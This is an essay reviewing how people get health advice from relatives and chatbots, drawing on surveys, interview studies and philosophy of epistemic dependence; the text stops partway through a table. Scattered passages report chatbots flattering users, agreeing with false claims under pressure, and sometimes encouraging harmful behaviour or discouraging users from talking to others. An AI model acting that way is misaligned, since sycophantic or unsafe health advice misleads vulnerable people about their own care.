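A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could detect some changes without the user pointing them out, such as a cough mentioned three times in a month. People who use one assistant for recipes, letters and travel may also mention a symptom in passing, as many of the Middlesbrough patients did to their families. An assistant with access to a man's shopping and calendar might detect a third order of antacids or a run of cancelled football matches. It would still miss his grey skin, or him getting up four times in the night, unless he let it use cameras and microphones at home.

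Memory may also make a chatbot less willing to contradict its user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The test did not use real people's histories. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect. The wife is more willing to contradict her husband because she knows that he plays things down.

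Reminders could partly replace a person who keeps raising the matter. At ten o'clock the man could ask his phone to check on him at half past, the deadline he had set for the antacid. The reminder would come even if his wife fell asleep or lost her nerve. However, he would have to admit that something might be wrong before he set it, and he could dismiss it without upsetting anyone. His wife's third request is harder to ignore, partly because he lives with her. None of the studies here tested whether a chatbot's reminders get people to a doctor.

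Personal agents, which are AI programs that can act through a user's email, browser and payment accounts, could take over much of the paperwork. An agent could book the appointment, write to an employer, order a prescription and call a taxi. In the Middlesbrough study, patients hoped for child minding or transport from 26 conversations and expected advice from 100. An agent could easily find transport, but if the children needed minding late at night it could only look for a stranger, whereas a grandmother may already have a key. Agents also spend the patient's own money, while relatives in the Nigerian interviews often helped by giving theirs.

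A relative at the appointment can tell the doctor that the pain began on Tuesday when the patient says it began that morning. An AI assistant could help prepare questions and record the appointment, but it could correct the patient's account only if he had told it something different earlier. Afterwards, the patient may need someone to help him to the car and stay the night.

Agents also normally need the user's consent. In the chest case, the wife calls the friend and the pharmacy although her husband does not want a fuss. An agent working for him would ordinarily stop when he told it to. Developers could build one that called for help against his wishes, but he might then refuse to tell it about his symptoms.

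### When family pressure is wrong or controlling

Relatives also press people into care they do not need. In *Understanding young adults’ reasons for seeking ‘clinically unnecessary’ urgent and emergency care*, most of the advice that young adults received came from family, friends and colleagues. Some encouraged a particular course of action, and others made the decision themselves because they thought the person unfit to make it. One man with a sprain had planned to go to a walk-in centre but went to an emergency department after a colleague told him that the centre probably could not do X-rays. Having no one to ask could also lead people to seek unnecessary care. Another interviewee, who was alone and convinced they were about to die, called an ambulance and said that nobody had been there to reassure them.

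Some families use illness to control a person, a danger that Freidson's critics also raised. A mother who comes to every appointment may be helping her daughter remember what the doctor said, or preventing her from asking about contraception. For a daughter controlled in this way, a chatbot's lack of persistence is an advantage, because she can ask it a question in private and ignore the answer without facing an argument.

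No one knows how many people use chatbots for this reason. The West Health survey's question about embarrassment comes closest to measuring this, but it did not separate relatives from doctors. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of those asking for guidance mentioned having sought other support, including from family, friends and professionals. The transcripts do not show whom the others would have asked instead.

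People who use a chatbot to escape family pressure still have to describe their relatives to it, and it has only their account. A sycophantic chatbot will tend to agree with a woman who complains about her mother, whether the mother is controlling or rightly worried. In either case the woman might type "my mother won't stop going on about this lump", and the chatbot should ask about the lump before agreeing with her.

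## People whose relatives cannot or will not help

Many people cannot turn to their family for health advice. A daughter may hide her questions from a controlling mother. Some people live alone, or wake in pain at three in the morning when everyone they know is asleep. Some have relatives who would sneer at the question or get the answer wrong. Others cannot bring themselves to raise the subject, or do not want to burden people who have troubles of their own. Some would see a doctor instead if they could afford one.

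For someone without a relative like the wife in the chest case, a chatbot is better compared with what that person would otherwise do, which may be to wait, search the web or follow bad advice. Chatbots have most to offer these people because they answer at any hour, often cost nothing and take no part in family quarrels. They can also give an outside opinion to someone like the late arriver in the stroke study whose small circle agreed that the numbness would pass.

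The benefit of chatbots is less clear for people who would otherwise search the web. In Bean and colleagues' trial, chatbot users did no better than a control group that mostly went online. If chatbots help people who have nobody to turn to, it may be because those people ask them questions they would not have asked anyone, rather than because chatbots give better answers than web pages do.

### Nobody there, or nobody awake

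*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis, and on interviews with 16 clinicians and advocates. Of the 53 adults, 32% had no access to a professional or a peer at the time. Some of them had a regular therapist, but one clinician noted that crises can happen outside office hours. One person's heart rate had reached 200 for the first time, which set off their existing anxiety about health, and they asked ChatGPT what was happening and when they should go to hospital.

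For 40%, the crisis began with a painful event involving another person, such as a death, an infidelity or a family fight. Sometimes the person they would normally have turned to was the cause. One respondent, whose only support was a boyfriend, wrote, "It was him I was having problems with, so I turned to AI."

Few of the 53 respondents had nobody in their lives. Only 7.5% had never tried turning to friends in a crisis, and 15.1% had never tried family. Most lacked someone to talk to at that hour or about that problem. After using the chatbot, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer, so for some the chatbot was a step toward a human adviser, much like a contact in Freidson's lay referral system. Nobody reported calling a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. The researchers, several of whom work for Microsoft, recruited people through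 a mental health charity's website and accepted only those who had used a chatbot, so the percentages do not describe people in crisis generally. A third of respondents had household incomes below $30,000.

There is less evidence that people turn to chatbots because of the hour. In the survey by West Health and Gallup, 42% of recent users said they had wanted help outside normal business hours. Doctors' offices are closed then, but most relatives are easier to reach in the evening than at noon. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) found that people with more symptoms of depression had more late-night use and more months with a raised share of conversations about loneliness. The data could not show why they used ChatGPT at night. Some may simply have been awake, since depression often disturbs sleep.

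### Relatives who are hostile or misinformed

Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *I had nobody to turn to*, surveyed 73 people online in August and September 2026, 60 of whom were LGBTQ+ (lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender, queer or another sexual or gender minority). The survey described 15 situations involving mental health, gender and sexual health, or relationships, and asked whether people had used a chatbot in each one or would use one.

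Several respondents thought a chatbot would treat them more fairly than the people they knew. A lesbian respondent in a rural, religious area, who was thinking about identifying as non-binary, said she would rather ask "an unbiased, non-judging chatbot" than a person who might be biased, and she expected better information from it. Another respondent had asked a chatbot how transitioning might affect their sexual orientation because they had not yet come out to anyone. Others lived among people who stigmatised mental illness, or had friends who did not understand what it meant to be transgender.

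Yet the LGBTQ+ respondents used chatbots less than the others did. The paper reports that 19.8% of LGBTQ+ respondents and 29.4% of the rest had used a chatbot in at least one of the 15 situations. But 29.4% of the 13 other respondents is not a whole number of people, so the figures are more likely averages across the situations. The researchers' statistical model estimated that LGBTQ+ respondents' use was 8.5 percentage points lower per situation, with a 95% credible interval from 18.6 points lower to 0.5 points higher. The gap was about 10 points for relationships and for mental health, and 5.4 points for gender and sexual health, where one might expect hostile relatives to matter most.

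Transgender respondents were the least enthusiastic about chatbots. A third felt positive about them overall, compared with 72.5% of the other LGBTQ+ respondents and 83.3% of everyone else. One transgender man feared that a chatbot might be connected to a government effort to track transgender people, and tried not to leave a record. Hobbs and colleagues point out that people who are hiding their identity have the most to gain from a private conversation with a chatbot and the most to lose if it leaks. Other respondents disliked how readily chatbots agreed with them, or said that their friends and family could help them better.

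Both findings can be true, because a chatbot may matter a great deal to someone with a hostile family even if most LGBTQ+ people have friends or online communities who understand them. The survey compared LGBTQ+ people with others, not people without support with people who have it. It is also too small to measure the gap reliably, since each of the 13 people in the comparison group counts for nearly eight percentage points. Respondents came from a paid survey platform, 71% were under 35, and the researchers discarded 27 of the 100 completed questionnaires because of poor quality or answers not mainly in English. The survey is better evidence of people's reasons than of how common those reasons are.

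Respondents found chatbots less biased, but they may be wrong. Hobbs and colleagues cite earlier tests in which language models gave stereotyped or subtly transphobic answers. A sycophantic chatbot will also seem fair to people whose families always disagree with them.

### Subjects too embarrassing to raise

In the June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, 18% of American adults, just over half of those who use chatbots for health, said they use them to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about. In the February–March poll by KFF, 36% of users said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking up health topics privately. Neither question distinguished between relatives and doctors, nor did West Health's question about embarrassment.

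If embarrassment drives people to chatbots, they should be more willing to use one for sensitive subjects than for ordinary ones. *LLMs for health* (Beets, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in September 2025 with 1,388 adults from a representative Dutch panel. Each person read two scenarios in which they consulted a chatbot about a health condition they had. One condition was easy to talk about, such as anaemia, and the other was more sensitive, such as an eating disorder. They then rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to use the chatbot.

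Average willingness to share personal information with the chatbot was 2.83 for the less sensitive conditions and 2.75 for the more sensitive ones. Sensitivity made no detectable difference, and the small gap was in the opposite direction from the one the embarrassment argument predicts.

This objection is weaker than it looks. Every scenario began after a visit to a doctor or psychologist, so the imagined patient had already told somebody. The researchers also did not ask how willing people would be to tell a relative. If a sensitive condition makes people slightly less willing to ask a chatbot but much less willing to ask a relative, a larger share of their questions will still go to the chatbot. And people who imagine having an eating disorder for a few minutes may not feel the shame that keeps a real patient silent.

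People who ask a chatbot about a problem they are hiding from their family share that information with the company that runs it. In KFF's poll, 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, as were 65% of those who had uploaded some. Among people who use chatbots for health information, Pew found that 29% were very or extremely comfortable sharing such information and 26% were not too or not at all comfortable. A partner who uses the same phone may also be able to read the conversation.

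### Fear of being a burden

Some people do not confide in relatives who would gladly listen. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had used a chatbot for emotional support and had recently experienced suicidal thoughts, self-harm or another mental health problem. They based their questions on Reddit posts in which people described using AI while in distress.

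The most common reason for choosing AI over a person, selected by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry someone. Fear of being judged or misunderstood followed at 53.0%. Only 40.1% said they had no one they trusted to talk to, and 30.7% said they could not afford professional help. Most (71.3%) were already in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. Many of these people had help available but found it hard to tell someone.

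When asked for their most important reason, 49.0% chose one to do with other people, such as burden or judgment, and 18.8% chose a barrier such as cost or waiting times. The researchers acknowledge that the list offered more reasons of the first kind, which may have widened the gap. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) reports that people interviewed about using chatbots for mental health similarly did not want to be seen as the friend who always has problems. Some said that a chatbot had not been their first choice for company.

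The fear of being a burden may often be mistaken. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and overestimated the inconvenience. If the same is true of illness, people who keep using a chatbot to spare their relatives may never learn that those relatives would have been willing to help. The experiments did not involve mental health crises, however, and some fears are well founded. One respondent was afraid to tell a professional because nobody could watch a husband with Alzheimer's disease if the respondent had to go into hospital.

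About three-quarters of the 202 said their conversations often or very often helped, and only 3.0% said they often did harm. People who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about the same benefits as the others but more harm. Overall, 54.0% had seen a chatbot encourage or normalise harmful behaviour, discourage them from talking to others, or reinforce an unfounded belief. The share was 44.1% among people without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% among those with them, and 90.5% among the 21 who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital that year. These figures are based on people's own recollections and do not show that chatbots made anyone worse, since people in greater distress may raise subjects that chatbots handle badly.

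About 33 people, or 16.3% of the sample, used AI as their only support. Seventy per cent of this group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, compared with 51.5% of the whole sample. The case for a chatbot is strongest for these people because they have no other support, but a bad answer could also hurt them most. The survey cannot show whether AI had replaced other support or whether they had none before.

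The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes a study that followed more than 2,000 people in English-speaking countries for a year. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, people who felt emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. Those who had increased their use then tended to report more isolation at the next survey. The study looked at people using chatbots for company, not for health advice. People are probably at little risk of losing friends by asking a chatbot about a rash, but they may lose friends if they stop telling anyone how they feel.

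### No affordable professional

Relatives and friends matter more when people have no doctor to go to, and chatbots might too. In KFF's poll, 19% of people who had used AI for health said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a professional, and 18% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Each group is about 6% of American adults. Among users under 30, 29% cited cost and 38% cited access. Among those with household incomes below $40,000, 32% cited cost and 25% cited access. The poll included only 458 users, so the figures for these smaller groups are rough.

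West Health found a larger difference by income. Of recent users earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% had used AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults had asked AI about mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults, but the uninsured were no more likely to have asked about physical health. Among adults who used social media for health in KFF's May 2026 survey, a third of the uninsured and a third of LGBT adults gave cost or the lack of a regular provider as a major reason, compared with 17% overall.

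Bad advice is more dangerous when no doctor will see the patient afterwards. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had an AI model score the safety of ChatGPT's replies in their volunteers' health conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About one conversation in five contained a reply that the model rated high-risk. For questions about symptoms or existing conditions, the share was 33% to 48%. Typical faults were giving unsafe advice about medicines and doses, leaving out warnings, and not sending people to a professional.

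The ratings worsened when the scoring model also had access to what the user had revealed in earlier conversations. The share of high-risk conversations rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of those that had seemed safe no longer did. Advice to fast or lift heavy weights may suit most adults but not someone with an ulcer or recent surgery. A wife or mother would often already know about the ulcer.

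The one-in-five figure is an estimate of risk, not of injuries. The researchers scored each conversation by its worst reply, which gave longer conversations more chances to fail, and most conversations scored 6 or 7 out of 7. They did not score advice from neighbours or medicine sellers, which might score worse on the same scale, as the case of the woman in Ibadan who took her neighbour's tramadol suggests. The study shows that poor access to doctors increases the need for advice but does not make a chatbot's advice any safer.

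### Whether the people with least support benefit most

Pew's survey measured chatbot use by income, education and age, and use was largely lower in the groups likely to have weaker networks. One might expect the opposite if chatbots mainly helped people with weak networks.

| Characteristic | Group most likely to use chatbots for health | Group least likely |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Upper income, 48% | Lower income, 28% |
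| Education | Four-year degree or more, 44% | High school or less, 23% |
| Age | 18 to 29, 44% | 65 and over, 17% |

Income and education are related to what a person's friends know, though they don't measure how many friends the person has. In Freidson's study, richer patients had scattered acquaintances who could point them to many more doctors. Older people are more likely to have lost a spouse and friends, and they use chatbots least. An 80-year-old widow who wakes in pain at night has more reason than most people to want an adviser that is always available, but she is less likely than her grandchildren to use a chatbot.

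In Pew's survey, 28% of lower-income adults and 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health. If West Health's figures on inability to pay apply to these groups, about 9% of lower-income adults use chatbots for health because they cannot pay for a doctor, compared with about 1% of upper-income adults. These estimates are rough because the two surveys define income groups differently and cover different periods. They suggest that better-off people get more of the convenience of chatbots, while poorer people are more likely to be using one in place of a doctor.

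Direct evidence on relationships is mixed. Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbots to Confidants*, surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six European countries in November 2025. People who had used a chatbot for emotional support were more likely than others to be married or have a partner, and to report high social status. Non-users were more often single or widowed. In the United States, however, marriage was more common among non-users. The comparison did not adjust for age, and most users were between 25 and 44, which may largely explain why fewer of them were widowed. Emotional support also included everyday purposes such as managing stress, which 49.4% of users reported, while 17.6% reported seeking companionship to ease loneliness.

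*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), by contrast, found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to give companionship as their reason for using chatbots, though the coefficient (−0.03) looks small. The Chinese survey by Wang-Sun and colleagues found the least human support among people who relied most on AI for comfort. Lonely people may therefore be overrepresented among those who want a companion, and well-connected people among those who want information.

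Having a spouse is also a poor measure of support, as the late arrivers in the stroke study show. Researchers could ask people whom they would tell about a worrying symptom, as Dhand and colleagues asked stroke patients about their confidants, and then record whether each participant asked a chatbot and how soon they got care. If chatbots help people with few advisers most, the difference in delay between people with small and large networks should be smaller among chatbot users.

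## Relying on advice one cannot check

At half past ten at night, the man with the tight chest cannot check what his advisers tell him, such as whether a heart attack can feel like a tight belt or how fast an antacid should work. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means relying on another's word for something one cannot check oneself. Someone who asks a chatbot is in the same position, and has to decide how much to trust the answer before anyone knows whether it is right.

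### Why it can be rational to believe without proof

The philosopher John Hardwig began *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) with a list of things he believed without having evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat was only premature contractions. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but nobody lives long enough to do it for all of them.

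Suppose a cardiologist has good evidence that a patient's palpitations are harmless, and the patient has none. The patient may still have good reasons, such as the cardiologist's years of training and careful examination, to think that the cardiologist has such evidence. Hardwig argues that this is enough to make the patient's belief rational, even if the patient could never carry out the tests or understand the results. But the patient's reasons are about the cardiologist and are not further evidence that the heart is healthy, so someone must have the actual evidence. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of what was known. Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig cites a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the experiment alone.

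Hardwig argued that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. In his view, a person who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs, and a patient should not read up on an illness and then make the diagnosis. Laypeople may refuse to believe an expert they suspect of bias, lying or covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument itself.

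A layperson can also ask one expert about another, as when a family doctor recommends a cardiologist. This lengthens the chain of trust, but the layperson still depends on other people's judgment. Freidson's lay referral system is such a chain, and it works well in the chest case because each call brings the question closer to somebody with an ECG machine. Some links need no expertise. Hardwig believes a service station attendant who says the oil is fine, because the attendant has looked, and a wife who says her husband is grey can be believed for the same reason.

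### Goldman's tests for a sister, a doctor and a chatbot

Hardwig described the layperson's trust as blind. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman found this too pessimistic. He imagined a novice listening to two experts who disagree, and listed five things that could justify believing one over the other: their arguments and replies to objections, the agreement of other experts, ratings and credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

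Suppose a woman has had a cough for a month and asks her sister, her doctor and a chatbot whether it is serious. The table shows how far she could apply each test herself.

| Test | Sister | Doctor | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | Partly: she remembers years of verdicts, mostly on minor complaints | Barely: she sees few other patients' results | Barely: a few past answers predict little about the next |
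| Credentials | Yes, though there are usually none | Yes, in a public register | Partly: test scores but no medical licence |
| Interests | Yes | Partly | Barely: the company's interests act through training |
| Agreement of others | Yes, though relatives often share a source | Yes, if she can afford a second opinion | Yes, though other chatbots may make the same mistakes |
| Answers to objections | Yes: the sister soon runs out of answers | Partly: appointments are short | Barely: it always produces an answer |

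Goldman thought experts' track records might be the best evidence, but a novice who cannot judge an expert's answers seems unable to judge how many were right. His solution is that a claim novices cannot judge at one time can become obvious to them later. Only someone with special knowledge can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a patient who cannot choose a treatment can often tell afterwards whether it worked.

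Goldman adds that a patient's recovery counts as evidence only if it is faster than it would have been without the treatment. This is a serious problem for everyday illness. If nine coughs in ten clear up by themselves, an adviser who always says "it's nothing" will be right nine times out of ten. The sister or the chatbot could build up an excellent reputation this way. But the woman has other evidence about her sister, including whether she exaggerates and whether she admits mistakes.

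She sees very little of her doctor's track record. Goldman suggests instead trusting people whom proven experts have trained or vouched for, and a medical licence does roughly this job. Researchers have tested chatbots on far more cases than any sister has faced, but the results vary with the illness and how the tester records the answer. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey* that performance also varies between models and with the question's wording. If the woman saved her conversations, she could compare a chatbot's old answers with what happened more exactly than she could compare her sister's advice from memory, but the company may have replaced the model by then.

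An adviser's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The woman probably knows that her sister hates hospitals, or would have to mind the children. A chatbot has no such personal stake, but its developer gains when users come back. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in training shows how an interest in pleasing users can affect answers, and no user could have detected this from a single reply.

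### When a second opinion adds nothing

Agreement is the test people misjudge most easily. Goldman used probability to show that a second opinion counts only if the second adviser is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. The second opinion multiplies the odds by this ratio:

P(second agrees, given that the first is right) ÷ P(second agrees, given that the first is wrong)

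Suppose the woman starts with a 10% chance that her cough is serious, which is odds of 1 to 9. Her sister calls 80% of serious coughs serious, but also 20% of harmless ones. If the sister says this cough is serious, the odds quadruple to 4 to 9, or about 31%. If a brother who is equally reliable independently reaches the same conclusion, the odds quadruple again to 16 to 9, or 64%. If he just repeats what his sister says, he is equally likely to agree with her whether she is right or wrong, so the chance stays at 31%. Goldman shows that this can hold even if the brother doesn't copy her every time. If he agreed with her 40% of the time when she was right and 40% of the time when she was wrong, his agreement would still add nothing.

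Relatives can therefore agree without adding much evidence, as in the closed networks of the stroke study. A second doctor is more likely to have examined the patient separately. Asking a second chatbot costs nothing, but the second one may share the first one's errors. The sister may also have asked the same chatbot before giving her opinion.

### Why a good reply may show little

Goldman proposed a test for listeners who cannot follow the technical points in a dispute between experts. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warned against relying on quick, smooth replies, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing more.

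The woman, however, can raise only a novice's objections, and answering those doesn't show much expertise. Her sister will soon fall back on "Mum had one just like it", and the woman can then see where her sister's knowledge ends. A chatbot can write a fluent reply to any objection, whether its first answer was right or wrong. It may also give in, since models tested by Tang and colleagues often ended up endorsing a false claim when the user persisted. She can't learn much about her cough from either response. She would do better to show the chatbot's answer to a pharmacist or doctor and listen to their objections, which is closer to the debate Goldman had in mind.

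Citations give someone without medical training something to check. One of the researchers on DeVerna and colleagues' paper had gallstones and searched Google for a suitable diet. An AI-generated summary described a diet that would supposedly get rid of them and cited an article from the Mayo Clinic, a well-known American hospital group, but the article called the remedy ineffective and risky. Anyone who opened the link could have found the mistake, but the link also made the summary look reliable.

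### Zagzebski on replacing one's own reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued in the 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* that once a person has identified a good authority, they should stop giving any weight to their own opinion. Under this "preemption" thesis, the authority's belief replaces the person's other reasons for and against a claim instead of adding to them.

Zagzebski (2017) argues in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* that people cannot tell whether one of their mental states fits the world without relying on other mental states that they could also question. Everyone therefore has to trust their own faculties, and because other people have much the same faculties, consistency requires some trust in them too. Some people deserve more trust. According to Baril's review of *Epistemic Authority*, a person should treat someone as an authority after conscientiously judging that believing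 them is more likely than working the matter out alone to produce a belief that survives later reflection. Zagzebski extends this idea to instruments such as thermometers and GPS systems.

An invented example shows why it might be better to let advice replace one's own reasons than to add it to them. Suppose a doctor is right about 90% of coughs and a patient about 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 42% of the time, and the doctor will be right in six out of seven of those disagreements. A patient who always follows the doctor is right 90% of the time, while one who overrules the doctor in a random half of their disagreements is right 75% of the time.

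The example assumes that the patient cannot tell which disagreements are the exceptions, but a patient sometimes can if they know something the doctor does not, such as an allergy missing from the notes. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, a 2015 paper, argues that replacing all one's earlier reasons has problematic results. Baril objects instead to the step from trusting oneself to trusting others. If people should trust themselves only because it spares them inner conflict, this is like trusting oneself in order to win a cupcake, which gives no reason to trust anyone else.

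*Expert Authority and Its Assessment*, a 2025 paper, points to a further tension between using evidence to choose an authority and then believing what it says simply because it is an authority. Choosing the authority is the hard part for a chatbot user.

### Whether a chatbot can be an authority

Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that AI systems can be "artificial epistemic authorities". Some detect disease on scans more accurately than doctors do. Patients cannot follow a radiologist's reasoning either, so an AI system's opacity should not disqualify it. If authority depends on being reliably better placed to find the truth, a machine can have it without holding beliefs or intending to inform anyone.

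Opponents think authority requires more than accuracy. *Experts or Authorities?*, a 2024 paper, denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however well they predict. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that large language models cannot be authorities if nobody can hold them accountable. Philosophers also usually define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate, which present AI systems probably lack, so *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis, considers whether to revise such definitions.

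Much of this dispute is about who deserves the word "authority", and the woman with the cough does not need to settle it. It is sensible to believe a thermometer even though nobody can hold it accountable. But a thermometer does one thing, and she can check it against another. Lange's strongest examples are also narrow diagnostic tools. A general chatbot answers questions about coughs, moles and chest pain in much the same manner, so she cannot easily tell which of these it handles well. In the ChatGPT Health test, the system was reliable on stroke and poor on worsening asthma, a difference few people at home could have guessed.

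Lange rejects preemption for AI, partly because users may assume that an accurate system has already taken their own reasons into account. Lange would treat its output as one strong reason among others. People should defer to a recognised AI authority by default, but hold back in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which it has proved reliable;
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
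- a comparably reliable authority disagrees;
- the user has relevant evidence that the system probably did not consider.

The last condition is the easiest to apply at home, because users can look back at what they typed. If the chatbot reassures the man with the tight chest and his wife then says he looks grey, he has a reason to stop relying on its answer. The first condition is much harder for him to apply, since he would need to know how well the chatbot performs on chest pain.

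### How people judge and check health information

Americans say they want many of the qualities Goldman recommends looking for. In Pew Research Center's October 2025 survey, 75% of adults said it was extremely or very important that people giving them health information have medical training, and 73% said the same about being open about conflicts of interest. Only 23% said this about being likeable. Half of adults find it at least somewhat difficult to judge whether health information is accurate.

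Pew Research Center also asked people who use each source how accurate its information is.

| Source | Users who call its information extremely or very accurate |
|---|---|
| Healthcare providers | 65% |
| Major health websites | 48% |
| AI chatbots | 18% |
| Social media | 7% |

Among chatbot users, 23% called the information not too or not at all accurate, and most of the rest called it "somewhat accurate". But 48% found chatbots highly convenient, and people may use a convenient source without trusting it much. Of those who often get health information from chatbots, 45% rated it highly accurate, compared with 13% of less frequent users. Frequent use may build trust, or people who already trust chatbots may use them more. Frequent users may also have seen many of their minor complaints clear up, which could make the advice seem accurate.

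In May 2026, KFF asked adults how confident they were that they could tell true health information from false. Of those surveyed, 80% were at least somewhat confident they could do so with information from a doctor, 77% with information from family and friends, 61% with social media and 56% with AI tools. These answers probably reflect how much people trust each source rather than how well they can judge it, because few patients could catch a doctor's mistake. If so, the high figure for family and friends does not show that people can spot their relatives' errors.

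KFF suggests that this confidence may explain why few people check what they read, but its figures on checking cover only social media. Among people who use social media for health, 36% follow up with a doctor at least most of the time. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people online, of whom only 63 had used chatbots for health information. About 19% of those 63 had cross-checked the information and 48% had followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. The users may have been wary enough to ignore some answers without checking them. The sample is too small for precise rates, and the survey predates most of the growth in chatbot use.

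*Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools* (Alon and Levkovich, 2026) reviews 27 studies published since 2022. Concerns about credibility and trust were the most common barrier, appearing in 13 of the studies, often where an answer lacked citations or its citations were hard to interpret. Only five studies reported on features that help people check answers, such as visible sources or a way to save answers and return to them. These counts do not show how many users worry about credibility or check what they are told. Alon and Levkovich argue that when people receive one coherent answer instead of several sources to compare, they tend to judge it by its clarity and apparent confidence.

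Judging an answer also takes mental effort. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to think aloud while using a chatbot based on GPT-4o to work through two of six invented health problems, such as migraine or high blood pressure. "Metacognitive demands" refers to the effort of monitoring and controlling one's own thinking, such as noticing that one has not understood an answer. The researchers cite earlier work showing that people often fail to do this unless they run into difficulty or someone prompts them. A fluent answer gives the reader little difficulty. Thinking aloud is itself a prompt, so the participants may well have monitored themselves more closely than they would at home.

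### What differs from relying on relatives

The problem is largely not new, because people have always depended on relatives whose advice they could not check. Women in Low and colleagues' interviews accepted family explanations for their symptoms, and the woman in Ibadan took her neighbour's tramadol. Hardwig's argument covers relatives as well as chatbots, and a chatbot has at least been trained on medical text that most relatives have never read. A chatbot's advice is also easier to check in one respect. A woman may offend her sister by taking her advice to a third person, but she can ask a chatbot for its sources, or show its answer to a doctor, without offending anyone.

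People usually know a good deal about the limits of their relatives' knowledge. A sister may give good advice about babies but poor advice about heart problems, and her voice may show when she is guessing. Lange argues that AI systems lack such signs of failure. This is too strong for current chatbots, which often hedge their advice, but a standard caution to see a doctor does not help people tell good answers from bad ones if it appears with both.

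Relatives and friends also make many claims that the listener can partly check. A man whose wife says he looks grey can look in the mirror. When a friend describes his own heart attack, the listener knows it is one man's experience and can discount it accordingly. When a chatbot attributes a man's chest tightness after dinner to reflux, the claim depends on medical knowledge he lacks and on a description he wrote himself.

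He can still consider what would happen if the advice were wrong. If he goes to hospital unnecessarily, somebody there can examine him and correct the mistake, and he loses an evening and perhaps has to pay a bill. If he wrongly stays at home, nobody will correct the mistake unless his symptoms get worse or his wife intervenes. He can therefore reasonably accept advice to go to hospital on weaker grounds than advice to stay at home, whether it comes from a chatbot, his wife or his friend. In the slums of Ibadan, where few people have health insurance, an unnecessary trip costs a family more, so they would need better grounds for making it.

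## What happens when many people get the same advice

About 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). Some of them must be describing much the same symptoms as the man with the tight chest. If his wife misjudges a symptom, her mistake affects only their household, but a chatbot can repeat its mistake to anyone who asks a similar question. Mistakes that many advisers make together because they share a source are called correlated errors, and they can leave a patient with several opinions that are worth little more than one.

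### When a second adviser helps

Suppose a man asks several relatives how many days a cough can last before a doctor should look at it, and takes the average of their answers. Averaging cancels some of their errors, but how much it cancels depends on whether they tend to err together. If the relatives are equally reliable and their guesses are right on average, the variance of the averaged guess is

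σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Here σ² is the variance of one relative's guess, which measures how widely such guesses scatter around the right answer, and n is the number of relatives. The correlation between any two relatives' errors is ρ (rho), which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error.

If a typical guess is off by 7 days (σ = 7), averaging the guesses of five relatives with unrelated errors reduces the typical error to about 3 days. If ρ is 0.5, averaging five guesses reduces it only to 5.4 days. Asking more relatives shrinks the (1 − ρ)/n part but not the ρ part, so the typical error never falls below about 5 days, which is what the man would get by averaging two independent guesses.

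Families more often choose between two answers, such as seeing a doctor today or waiting, than average numbers. A second adviser helps because a disagreement warns the patient to check. Two relatives who are each wrong 20% of the time, independently of each other, are both wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Exactly one of them is wrong 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), and the patient then hears two different answers. If a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and a relative repeats its answer, both are wrong 10% of the time, and the patient gets no warning.

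| Advisers | Both wrong | They disagree | Both right |
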